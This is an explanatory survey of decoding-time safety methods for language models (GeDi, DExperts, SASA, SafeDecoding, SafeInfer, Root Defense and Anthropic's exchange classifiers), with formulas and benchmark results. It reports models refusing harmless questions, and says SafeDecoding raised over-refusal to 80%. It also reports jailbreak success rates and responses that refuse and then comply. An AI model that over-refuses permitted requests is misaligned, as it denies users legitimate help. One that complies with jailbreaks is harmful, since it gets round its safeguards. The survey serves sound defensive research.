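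Another of their experiments suggests that perplexity, the main measure of text quality in most of the work that followed, can miss a noticeable drop in fluency. When they steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment without choosing among drafts, raters' fluency scores dropped from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Perplexity, which measures how surprising text is to a language model, hardly changed, going from 42.1 to 41.8.

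### Reweighting the candidate words

GeDi leaves the large model's hidden states alone and changes only its output probabilities. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a smaller language model on comments that each began with a code for "toxic" or "non-toxic". The smaller model can therefore make two predictions for the next word, one for a toxic text and one for a non-toxic text. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classification:

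P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

In this formula, "text" means everything so far plus one candidate word, and the two classes start out equally likely. Each probability on the right is the product of the probabilities that the smaller model gave to each token under that code. For example, if the two products are equal before the candidate is added, and the candidate has a probability of 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.06 under the toxic one, the probability that the text is non-toxic is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 0.25. GeDi also corrects for the length of the text, which this example ignores.

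The main benefit is speed. An ordinary classifier would have to process the text again for every candidate token, which means tens of thousands of runs to choose one. GeDi needs only two runs of the smaller model, because each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Comparing the two predictions also cancels whatever they have in common. For example, a smaller model trained on film reviews gives the word "cinematic" a high probability in both positive and negative texts, so the comparison does not steer every text towards films.

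GeDi then multiplies each word's original probability by its classification score, raised to a power ω:

new probability ∝ P(word) × P(non-toxic | text)^ω

The recommended settings use an ω of 30, which makes the steering aggressive. If two words are equally likely before steering, a word with a score of 0.55 becomes about 400 times as likely as one with a score of 0.45. GeDi also removes many of the lowest-scoring words altogether.

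Krause and colleagues used a guide with 345 million parameters to steer GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. Human raters scored 100 texts from each system for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average score fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how they had trained the guide. Ratings of linguistic quality, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 3.23 to 3.44 and 3.25 respectively.

DExperts dispenses with the classification. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two further copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the "expert" from 1.4 million comments that none of them had. At each step, the method adds the difference between their predictions to the logits of the base model, the one it is steering:

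new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

This is the same as multiplying each word's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and then rescaling. The multiplication boosts words to which the expert gives a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and a larger α strengthens the effect.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the unfinished sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word "her" would lead towards violence, while "his" could lead to something harmless, such as "his coat". The table works through one step with invented numbers, a three-word vocabulary and α = 2.

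| Word | Base logit | Base probability | Expert minus anti-expert | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 51% | −1.0 | 0.0 | 8% |
| his | 1.5 | 31% | 0.3 | 2.1 | 62% |
| a | 1.0 | 19% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 31% |

A blocklist could not do this because "her" is an ordinary word that is a problem only in this position. The anti-expert has learned from abusive comments how such sentences tend to continue, so subtracting its scores makes those continuations less likely.

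The anti-expert has learned the general style of online comments as well as their toxicity, so subtracting its logits alone would also push the text away from that style. Adding the expert's logits cancels most of this effect, because the expert has learned the same style.

To keep the text fluent, DExperts also discards all but the base model's most likely words before adding the difference, keeping just enough to cover 90% of the probability. This prevents the steering from promoting a word that makes no sense in the sentence. However, if the base model gives an offensive word a probability above 90%, that word is the only candidate left, and no value of α can remove it.

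### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They generated the usual 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts. The times in the table are for one continuation, all measured on the same type of GPU.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
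|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by about three-quarters, from 0.520 to 0.128, with a moderate rise in perplexity. GeDi left more toxicity than DExperts and more than doubled the perplexity. PPLM barely changed toxicity, even though it took about 270 times as long as unsteered generation. The two methods that only reweight the output did much better than PPLM, which changes the hidden states. This suggests that steering can work well without changing them.

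The comparison also shows that most of DExperts' improvement came from the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text. Sampling directly from the non-toxic expert, which was trained on non-toxic comments, gave a toxicity probability of 0.464, barely better than GPT-2 itself. The size of the two helper models hardly affected toxicity. The small ones, with 124 million parameters each, reduced it slightly more than the large ones but gave higher perplexity.

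Small helper models make the method practical for larger ones. Liu and colleagues applied the large version to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public interface, which gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The toxicity probability still fell from 0.515 to 0.111. They also found that about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to roughly match GeDi, so an operator could build an anti-expert for one kind of abuse.

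Running time depends on the size of the base model as well as the method. In the table, GeDi takes about three times as long as unsteered generation. On the larger GPT2-XL, Krause and colleagues found that GeDi increased the time per token by 58%, from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token in the same test. A guide of fixed size adds proportionally less time as the base model grows, whereas PPLM has to run the base model many times for each token.

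Because automatic classifiers make mistakes, especially with text by or about minorities, Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. In comparisons with each alternative, the raters more often judged DExperts less toxic. They judged it less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. This gain looks small next to the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 because the automatic measure reflects the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw individual ones, most of which would have been harmless with or without steering.

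These results do not show that steering beats a good filter. Welbl and colleagues' resampling filter achieved a larger relative reduction on non-toxic prompts, although on a different model. Liu and colleagues used only non-toxic prompts, so their comparison did not cover toxic prompts, where steering should have the clearest advantage.

A more basic doubt is whether the user still gets an answer when each word is steered. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts describes a woman who kissed a man, took sexy pictures with him in a photo booth "and watched him". GPT-2 continued with a sex scene in a bathroom. The steered version is fluent and harmless, but it tells a different story, in which the man plays drums with his band on a rooftop patio.

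That is acceptable for autocomplete but could matter a great deal when someone asks a factual question. If steering makes words about overdoses less likely, a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds might receive a fluent answer that leaves out the threshold. Unlike a refusal, this change is invisible to the user. GeDi and DExperts also apply the same steering strength whatever the user asks for, which later methods try to correct by taking the request into account.

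### Using the model's own representations

GeDi and DExperts need at least one extra language model, and that model must divide text into the same tokens as the one it steers. Some newer methods avoid the extra model by using information the main model already computes.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) present one such method, SASA, in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. They first ran about two million rated comments through the model they wanted to steer. For each comment, they kept the hidden state at the last token, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Toxic and non-toxic comments tend to fall in different regions, and a simple statistical formula gives the flat boundary that best separates them. The formula needs only the average position of each group and the spread of the points, so the language model itself isn't trained.

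During generation, SASA works out where the text would end up if each candidate word came next. The margin of a word is the distance from that point to the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side. SASA converts the margins into numbers between 0 and 1 with a softmax and adds them to the logits:

new logits = original logits + β × softmax(margins)

For example, after an abusive prompt that ended "I wish you", the probability of "die" fell from 3% to 0.3%. Ko and colleagues prove that this rule is the best compromise between a high score on the softmaxed margins and staying close to the original probabilities, with β setting the balance. The proof treats each word separately, so it does not guarantee the best compromise for a whole sentence.

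The team tested SASA on GPT-2 Large, Llama-2-7b (not instruction-tuned) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (instruction-tuned). They measured usefulness only by perplexity. The table gives the results for the first two models at the strongest setting, β = 500. The "challenging" prompts are a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that consistently led earlier models to write toxic text.

| Model and prompts | Toxicity probability, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
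|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.191 → 0.008 | 6.6 → 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b, non-toxic | 0.190 → 0.021 | 5.1 → 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging | 0.974 → 0.447 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

On the challenging prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.892 to 0.171, a much larger improvement than Llama-2's. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's hidden states more informative about toxicity. If so, SASA would work best on the kind of model people actually use, but comparing two models from different generations is weak evidence.

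SASA beat RAD, an earlier method that scores candidates with a separate model, in some tests but not others. On Llama-2 with the challenging prompts, SASA had a toxicity score of 0.447 and RAD 0.499 (lower is better), at about the same perplexity. On GPT-2 with the non-toxic prompts, RAD scored 0.012 at a perplexity of 10.1, while SASA scored 0.036. SASA's clearer advantage is its running time. Generating the test texts with Llama-2 took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD.

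The remaining failures show a limit of steering in general. One challenging prompt is a complaint about automated voices that "don't give a", and the steered model still completed the phrase with a swear word. Like DExperts, SASA changes the probabilities of only the most likely words, and here there may have been few alternatives to swearing among them. When the team also banned 403 words, the toxicity probability for Llama-2 fell from 0.447 to 0.080. But perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, apparently because the model often had to continue with a word that did not fit.

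Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, take the idea of an anti-expert and apply it inside a single model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller Llama 2 models, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a prediction. Applying the same final step to an earlier layer gives a rough prediction from that point in the process. DSCD combines the predictions of four layers:

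- the *output layer*, which is the last one;
- the *toxic layer*, where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe response differ most;
- the *safety layer*, whose prediction differs most from that of the toxic layer;
- the *hallucination layer*, whose prediction differs most from that of the output layer.

DSCD adds the predictions of the toxic and hallucination layers, subtracts that of the safety layer, and uses the result in place of an anti-expert:

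new probability ∝ output / (hallucination − safety + toxic)

Suppose the output layer gives an insult a probability of 0.30 and a neutral word 0.20, and the combined figure in brackets is 0.40 for the insult and 0.10 for the neutral word. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.75 for the insult and 2 for the neutral word. If these were the only two candidates, the insult's share would fall from 60% to 27%. As in DExperts, only words that are already plausible under the model are eligible, which here means those at least a tenth as likely as the top choice.

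The evidence doesn't fully support the layers' names. If the names were accurate, swapping the layers' roles should make the model much more harmful. But when Dong and colleagues swapped the roles in Llama2-7b-chat, the average share of safe responses fell only from 57.5% to 56.5%.

DSCD's developers tested it on four models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama2-7b-chat, a version of it without safety training, Mistral-7b-v0.1 and Qwen2-7b-instruct). They describe the method as detoxification, but their main test, SafeEdit, consists of adversarial requests for harmful content, so the results are more about compliance with harmful requests than about rude or hateful language. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, judged most of the responses, and GPT-4o judged some of them again. The table gives the average share of responses that each judge considered safe, with DSCD in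 the more accurate of its two modes.

| Model | Judge | Without DSCD | With DSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | RoBERTa | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | RoBERTa | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.6% |

The gains shrink by about two-thirds when GPT-4o scores the responses instead of RoBERTa. Dong and colleagues explain that RoBERTa reacts to particular words rather than the meaning of the response, which makes the GPT-4o figures more credible. DSCD on its own is a modest improvement by GPT-4o's scores.

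The DSCD paper tests usefulness better than most. It reports a fluency score based on short word sequences, which fell from 7.33 to 6.87 for Llama2-7b-chat, and also checks how well three of the models answered ordinary questions. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 41.8% of the time with DSCD and 39.3% without it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2's share of truthful answers rose from 43.1% to 48.0%. The other two models also improved slightly on both tests. Unlike perplexity, the two question-answering tests would probably reveal a method that kept its sentences fluent by avoiding the question.

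The more accurate mode finds the toxic layer separately for each request, which requires both a safe and an unsafe response to compare. A faster mode fixes the layer in advance, for example at layer 28 for Llama2-7b-chat. Its running times ranged from 14% less than the unsteered model's to 16% more. Part of this variation may come from response length, since shorter responses take less time to generate.

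### Looking ahead

All of these methods judge a word by itself or together with the text before it, but a harmless word can still lead somewhere harmful. The opening quotation marks in some RealToxicityPrompts prompts are an example. Ideally, a steering method would weight each word by a value function, the probability that the response will end up safe given the prompt and the part written so far:

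P(word | safe ending) ∝ P(word) × P(safe ending | text so far + word)

Suppose the model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the text has a 0.5 chance of ending safely after the first and a 0.9 chance after the second. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of a safe ending gives 0.30 and 0.36. After rescaling, the second word becomes more likely, at about 55%.

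Calculating the exact chance of a safe ending would mean summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000^20 possible sequences for the next 20 tokens. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this calculation with a method called Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), which uses a much simpler model of language to estimate how the text will continue.

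The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At every step it is in one of a fixed number of states, typically 4,096 here, and each state has its own probabilities for the next word and the next state. Because the future depends only on the current state, a standard algorithm can add up the probabilities of all the continuations exactly, and the work grows in proportion to their length instead of exponentially.

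Such a model retains little of the earlier text. When the team replaced "coach" with "employee" in the phrase "they fired the coach after just one", the model's predictions barely changed, although "season" follows much more naturally from "coach". LTLA therefore divides the task between the simpler model and GPT-2, whose hidden state contains much more about the earlier text. A single added layer converts that hidden state into probabilities for the simpler model's current state, and the simpler model uses them to estimate the future text. The simpler model can calculate most of the look-ahead in advance, so the method adds only 14% to the running time.

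With GPT-2 Large, LTLA lowered the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.254 to 0.015. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured usefulness by perplexity, which rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and by the variety of word combinations, which hardly changed. With much longer continuations of 1,000 tokens, the maximum toxicity score fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity stayed about the same.

Most of this improvement comes from looking ahead with a hidden Markov model, and very little from the new link to GPT-2's hidden states. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used only a hidden Markov model and already reached 0.016 at the same perplexity.

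The test may also favour LTLA, because the classifier that defines a "safe ending" was trained on Perspective API scores and the same API scored the results. Welbl and colleagues avoided this overlap. LTLA's classifier is also very simple, with a separate weight for each token, so it would probably be poor at detecting abuse that consists entirely of ordinary words.

A method's toxicity score is meaningful only relative to the baseline from the same study, so the figure of 0.015 cannot be compared with the 0.128 that DExperts achieved in 2021. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.520 then, but 0.254 in the LTLA study and 0.191 in Ko and colleagues' study. Changes to Perspective API probably explain much of the difference, and the studies may also have used different prompts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues nevertheless list the 2021 results for older methods beside their own. PPLM therefore appears to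 double GPT-2's toxicity, from 0.254 to 0.518, although it made almost no difference in the original test.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried LTLA on Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model that accepts images. The model captioned images from Hateful Memes, a collection of pictures combined with hateful or harmless text. LTLA reduced the maximum toxicity score from 0.249 to 0.188, while an instruction to avoid toxic language reduced it to 0.224. Compared with its results on GPT-2, LTLA reduced toxicity less and harmed fluency more, raising perplexity by about half, from 2.4 to 3.6.

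## The case for judging text in its context

Many output filters don't receive the user's request, and most of the steering methods described so far steer with the same strength whatever the user asked for. Supporters of context-aware safeguards argue that safeguards need this information because the same words can be an insult, a quotation or a warning. "You are worthless" is abuse if a chatbot writes it to a user, but it is a correct answer if the user wanted a line of dialogue translated, and a useful example if the chatbot is explaining what emotional abuse sounds like. A reply can also be hateful without containing an offensive word, such as "Yes, most of them are" in response to someone who asks whether the members of an ethnic group are criminals.

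Researchers use "context" to mean the rest of the sentence, the comment that someone is answering, the user's request, a document supplied with the request, or the rules of the product. Evidence that one kind of context matters does not necessarily apply to the others.

The words around a harmful phrase matter because they can show that the writer is repeating it to object. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on pairs of online comments. In each pair, one comment uses harmful language and the other repeats part of it to object. For example, one person calls feminism a divisive force in society, and another repeats the phrase to reject it. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20.0% of the objections to hate speech, and GPT-4 flagged 8.9%. The margins of error are wide, at about 7.5 and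 5 percentage points. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the objections in which it had misclassified the repeated language as the commenter's own, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Prompts that explained the difference between using harmful language and repeating someone else's reduced the errors.

The evidence for considering earlier conversation is weaker. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), showing people the previous comment and the discussion title changed the toxicity label of only 5.2% of comments in one dataset, and adding the same context did not improve any of the classifiers tested. Studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) notes that context can make a comment seem either more or less toxic. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*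 (2021), Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia showed people the conversation, and most of the corrected labels changed from toxic to non-toxic. But they cite an earlier test on 250 comments in which most changes were from non-toxic to toxic.

These studies all looked at comments between people, which often make sense on their own. A chatbot's response answers a particular request, so context probably matters more for chatbots than the 5.2% suggests.

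A classifier given the context won't necessarily use it. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a test with images and text in which small changes to a situation reverse the correct decision. The score combines how well a model diagnoses the situation with how often it acts correctly across paired versions. When the rules changed, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored 17.7% and JudiAct, a guard trained for the task, scored 70.2%. JudiAct scored only 42.0% on another kind of change.

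### "Context-aware decoding" in its other sense

The phrase "context-aware decoding" also names a method unrelated to toxicity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it to make models follow a document supplied with a question, even when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. In their example, they gave LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and it still answered that Argentina had won two.

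The method runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

new logits = (1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it

Suppose "two" has a logit of 2.0 and "three" has 1.5 with the document, and they have 3.0 and 0.5 without it. The document has made "three" more likely, but "two" still leads by 62% to 38%. With α = 1, the new logits are 1.0 for "two" and 2.5 for "three", so "three" leads by 82% to 18%. Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose documents contained a deliberately altered answer. The share of answers from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA that matched the document rose from 9.6% to 37.7%.

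The formula resembles DExperts, with the run that lacks the document in place of the anti-expert. But it could have the opposite effect on safety, because it makes a model follow the supplied text more closely whatever the text contains. An abusive document might well lead to more abusive output. The older meaning of "context-aware decoding" is still in use, for example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), so a paper with the phrase in its title may not be about safety.

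### Cleaning up the prompt

Context-aware self-detoxification, or CMD, starts from a conflict inside steered decoding. A language model tries to continue the prompt it was given. If the prompt is abusive, a method that forbids abuse pulls the text away from its natural continuation, and the result may not fit. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CMD*, found that more toxic prompts led to more toxic output, and that hiding the toxic parts of the prompt greatly reduced the effect. They therefore had the model clean up the prompt first, in three steps:

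1. It finds the toxic parts of the prompt and replaces them with a placeholder.
2. It fills each gap with harmless words of similar meaning.
3. It continues from the rewritten prompt.

Existing models were poor at the first step. GPT2-XL found 3.8% of the toxic parts and Mistral-7B-Instruct found 13.1%. The team used separate programs to produce 15,000 worked examples, then trained the models to write out all three steps themselves. An extra term in the loss pushed the models away from toxic continuations. CMD therefore combines training with decoding, but the training is light. For GPT2-XL, it adjusts 2.5 million added parameters and leaves the original 1.6 billion unchanged.

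The table gives toxicity probabilities on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 80.5% | 25.6% | 41.3 |
| GPT2-XL with DExperts | 56.1% | 12.6% | 65.9 |
| GPT2-XL with CMD | 17.0% | 4.2% | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.5% | 20.9% | 47.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct with CMD | 9.5% | 3.7% | 41.7 |

The table leaves out GeDi because its published figures contradict each other. Its reported toxicity probability on toxic prompts is 3.5%, but its average maximum score is 0.64. A toxicity probability of 3.5% means that 96.5% of the prompts had a maximum score below 0.5, so the average could not exceed about 0.52.

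CMD's own results show lower toxicity and lower perplexity at once. The toxicity comparison favours CMD, however, because Perspective API was used both to select the least toxic continuations for its training data and to score the results. Human ratings support only part of the claim. Raters found CMD's text more coherent than DExperts' in 43% of comparisons and less coherent in 11%. On consistency with the prompt, which CMD was supposed to protect, it was rated better in 37% and worse in 34%.

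Rewriting can also leave the insult in place. In one of the paper's examples, "You are the stupid one for trying" becomes "You are the not smart one for trying".

A more basic problem is that CMD treats the toxic part of a prompt as something to remove, when the user may be asking about those words. Tang and colleagues mention mediation as a setting where a refusal would be unhelpful, and CMD does at least produce a reply there. But a mediator who asks whether a message amounts to a threat needs the model to read the message as it was sent.

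### Comparing the model with a safer copy

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the request intact and uses a second copy of the model to assess it. The paper reports that when a jailbreak succeeds, words that would begin a refusal are usually still among the model's most likely first tokens. The method tries to make these words the most likely when the request should be refused.

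The safer copy is cheap to make. The team gave the model 36 harmful requests, kept the responses that GPT-4 judged to be proper refusals, and trained a copy of the model on them. During generation both copies read the whole conversation. SafeDecoding takes the tokens that rank highly in both, going down the two lists until it has at least five in common, and gives each one a new probability:

new probability ∝ p + α × (p′ − p)

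Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the safer copy's, and α is 3. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, and the safer copy gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The new values are 0.15 and 0.80, so if these were the only two candidates, "Sorry" would rise from 25% to 84%. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the difference would be close to zero and the original probabilities would barely change.

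SafeDecoding does this for only the first two tokens, and the original model then generates the rest alone. The opening words largely determine whether a chat model complies, and stopping after two tokens keeps the method fast. It added 7% to the time per token for Vicuna, an open chat model with little safety training, and 3% for Llama 2.

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against six kinds of jailbreak. These succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time against unprotected Vicuna, and between 0% and 9% of the time with SafeDecoding. For Llama 2, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 4%. On MT-Bench, which scores ordinary tasks such as writing and coding out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 with SafeDecoding and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07.

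Two tokens are not always enough, because in 31 of 250 responses (12%) the model first refused and then complied, though the paper calls such cases rare. The paper's main measure would also miss them, because it counts a response as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Harm ratings by GPT-4 are less prone to this problem, and they also fell sharply for Vicuna, from between 3.6 and 4.9 out of 5 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

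MT-Bench is also a limited test because its tasks rarely resemble harmful requests, so the two copies are unlikely to respond differently to them. A copy trained only on refusals is most likely to go wrong on harmless questions that sound alarming, and later papers tested such questions.

### A safety vector and an unsafe copy

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, in *SAFEINFER*, a 2025 paper, combine a change to the hidden states with a change to the output.

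The first part of SafeInfer uses about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers and then one more question. As the model processes them, SafeInfer records the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It averages each head's output over the prompts and adds up the averages to get a "safety vector". During generation, it adds this vector, multiplied by 0.5, to the hidden state at the ninth layer, about a third of the way through the model. The vector is the same for every request, so this part does not respond to context.

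The second part does. The team trained another copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, so that it would tend to comply. At each step SafeInfer takes the higher of the two probabilities for every word, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and subtracts nearly all of the result from the main model's probability:

score = p − 0.99 × c

Here p is the probability from the model with the safety vector and c is the rescaled maximum. In a vocabulary of two words, suppose this model gives "Sure" 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.40, and the unsafe copy gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The maxima are 0.95 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30. "Sure" then scores −0.10 and "Sorry" scores 0.11, so "Sorry" ranks first. If the two models agree, c equals p and every word's score is 1% of its original probability, so the order of the words stays the same.

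The table shows how often Llama 2 gave harmful answers to three sets of harmful questions. GPT-4 judged the answers, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments on more than 93% of a sample. Self-CD, an earlier method, applies the contrast from *Trusting Your Evidence* to safety by comparing the model's output with and without a safety instruction.

| Version of Llama 2 | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | TechHazardQA |
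|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.0% | 49.1% | 43.0% |
| Self-CD | 3.3% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Safety vector only | 14.6% | 23.6% | 45.6% |
| Unsafe copy only | 1.9% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| SafeInfer (both parts) | 2.7% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the comparison with the unsafe copy. The safety vector alone helped much less, and not at all on TechHazardQA. This fits the 2021 comparison of PPLM and DExperts, where changing the output worked far better than changing the hidden states. SafeInfer was much less effective on Mistral, where harmful answers fell from 65.0% to 21.5% on AdvBench and only from 72.4% to 48.3% on TechHazardQA. The paper also reports a drop from 21.6% to 1.1% for Llama 2 on its own benchmark, HarmEval, which was also the source of the examples for both parts of the method.

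Usefulness fell only slightly. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, went from 46.9% to 46.5%, and its score on school mathematics from 22.3% to 22.1%. On XSTest's harmless questions that sound harmful, over-refusal rose from 17.8% to 20.1%, whereas SafeDecoding raised it to 80.3%. The paper's explanation of how refusals were counted is confusing because it refers to counting full compliance, but an independent test of SafeDecoding also showed increased over-refusal.

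### Correcting a response as it grows

That test comes from *Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025). Their method, Root Defense, checks every token of the response, not just the first two, using a very simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state. The team trained the classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At each step, the method takes the model's most likely next tokens, computes the hidden state that would follow each one, and uses the classifier's scores to choose one. The choice depends on both the request and the response so far, because the hidden state reflects both.

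The classifier learned from requests, and it was bad at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. After a harmful request, the words of a refusal scored closer to the "harmful" side than the words of a compliant answer. The difference was consistent enough to be useful, and the published formula picks the candidate with the *highest* score. The classifier may be detecting the model's representation of a request as harmful, which would be strongest just as the model begins to refuse. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a method that chooses the less harmful token.

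Zeng and colleagues sampled five responses to each question. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI questions that led to harmful answers and the percentage of XSTest questions that led to refusals.

| Model | Harmful answers: no defence | SafeDecoding | Root Defense | Refusals: no defence | SafeDecoding | Root Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 72 | 12 |
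| Qwen2 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 64 | 12 |

The two papers measured refusals differently, as their figures for unmodified Llama 2 show (64% here and 17.8% in the SafeInfer test). In both, SafeDecoding caused a large increase in refusals. It over-refused even though it used the conversation as context, presumably because the model's safer copy had learned only when to refuse.

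Root Defense appears to block as much harm as SafeDecoding without refusing more often, but the team may have undercounted its refusals. They searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and Root Defense often declines in other words. When someone asked for the best way to steal a car, the steered model began as if to answer and then continued that it "is not advisable and doing so is illegal". If the model turned away a harmless question like this, the search would miss it.

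GPT-4's ratings of answers to harmless questions suggest that Root Defense makes models modestly less helpful. Helpfulness fell from 4.55 to 4.41 out of 5 for Vicuna-13B and from 4.59 to 4.24 for Llama 2. SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score further, to 4.23, but left Llama 2's unchanged at 4.59.

Zeng and colleagues also report that Root Defense sped up Vicuna-7B from 42 to 73 tokens per second. The gain comes from a small added component that predicts the next hidden state without running the whole model. Without this component, the safety check slowed generation to 21 tokens per second, about half the original speed. Like DExperts and SASA, Root Defense can choose only among the model's likely tokens, so it fails if none of them leads to a safe answer.

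### Judging the exchange

Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for requests and another for responses. Cunningham and colleagues found that this split was a weakness, because some responses look harmless unless they are read with the request. Their successor system, the largest published test of context in an output filter, replaces the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores each new batch of response tokens in the context of that request, and it can stop the response at any point.

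The team reused the classifier they had trained on requests and ran it on the whole exchange, so they did not need to train a new kind. However, it may share a fault that Lenin and colleagues found in their own guard, which had learned to classify the request and made little use of the response. Lenin and colleagues' matched-pair test would show whether the exchange classifier has this fault.

Switching to the exchange classifier also raised the safeguard's compute use by 50%, because the older design had checked responses with a smaller model. The team first reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only leads to a second check. The first classifier passed on about 10% of traffic. It was about a third of the size of the second,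 so if a full check takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that used by the first stage. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer model and faster software account for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade.

The next step was to reduce the first stage's computation to almost nothing. A linear probe takes the protected model's activations (the numbers that make up its hidden states), multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

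A probe that reacts to single tokens would raise constant false alarms, so the team averages its scores over 16 tokens in training. They also changed the training loss. In the 2025 version, every opening of a harmful response counted as harmful, even if the opening itself was innocent. The new loss gives each position a weight that grows with the probe's own score:

weight at position t = e^(score at t) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

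If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score an innocent opening low without penalty, as long as its score rises when the harm appears. In a harmless response, the same rule puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm, the one that would have cut off the response.

On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as the larger of the two separate classifiers. Combining them worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so its false alarms probably affect scientists more than other users.

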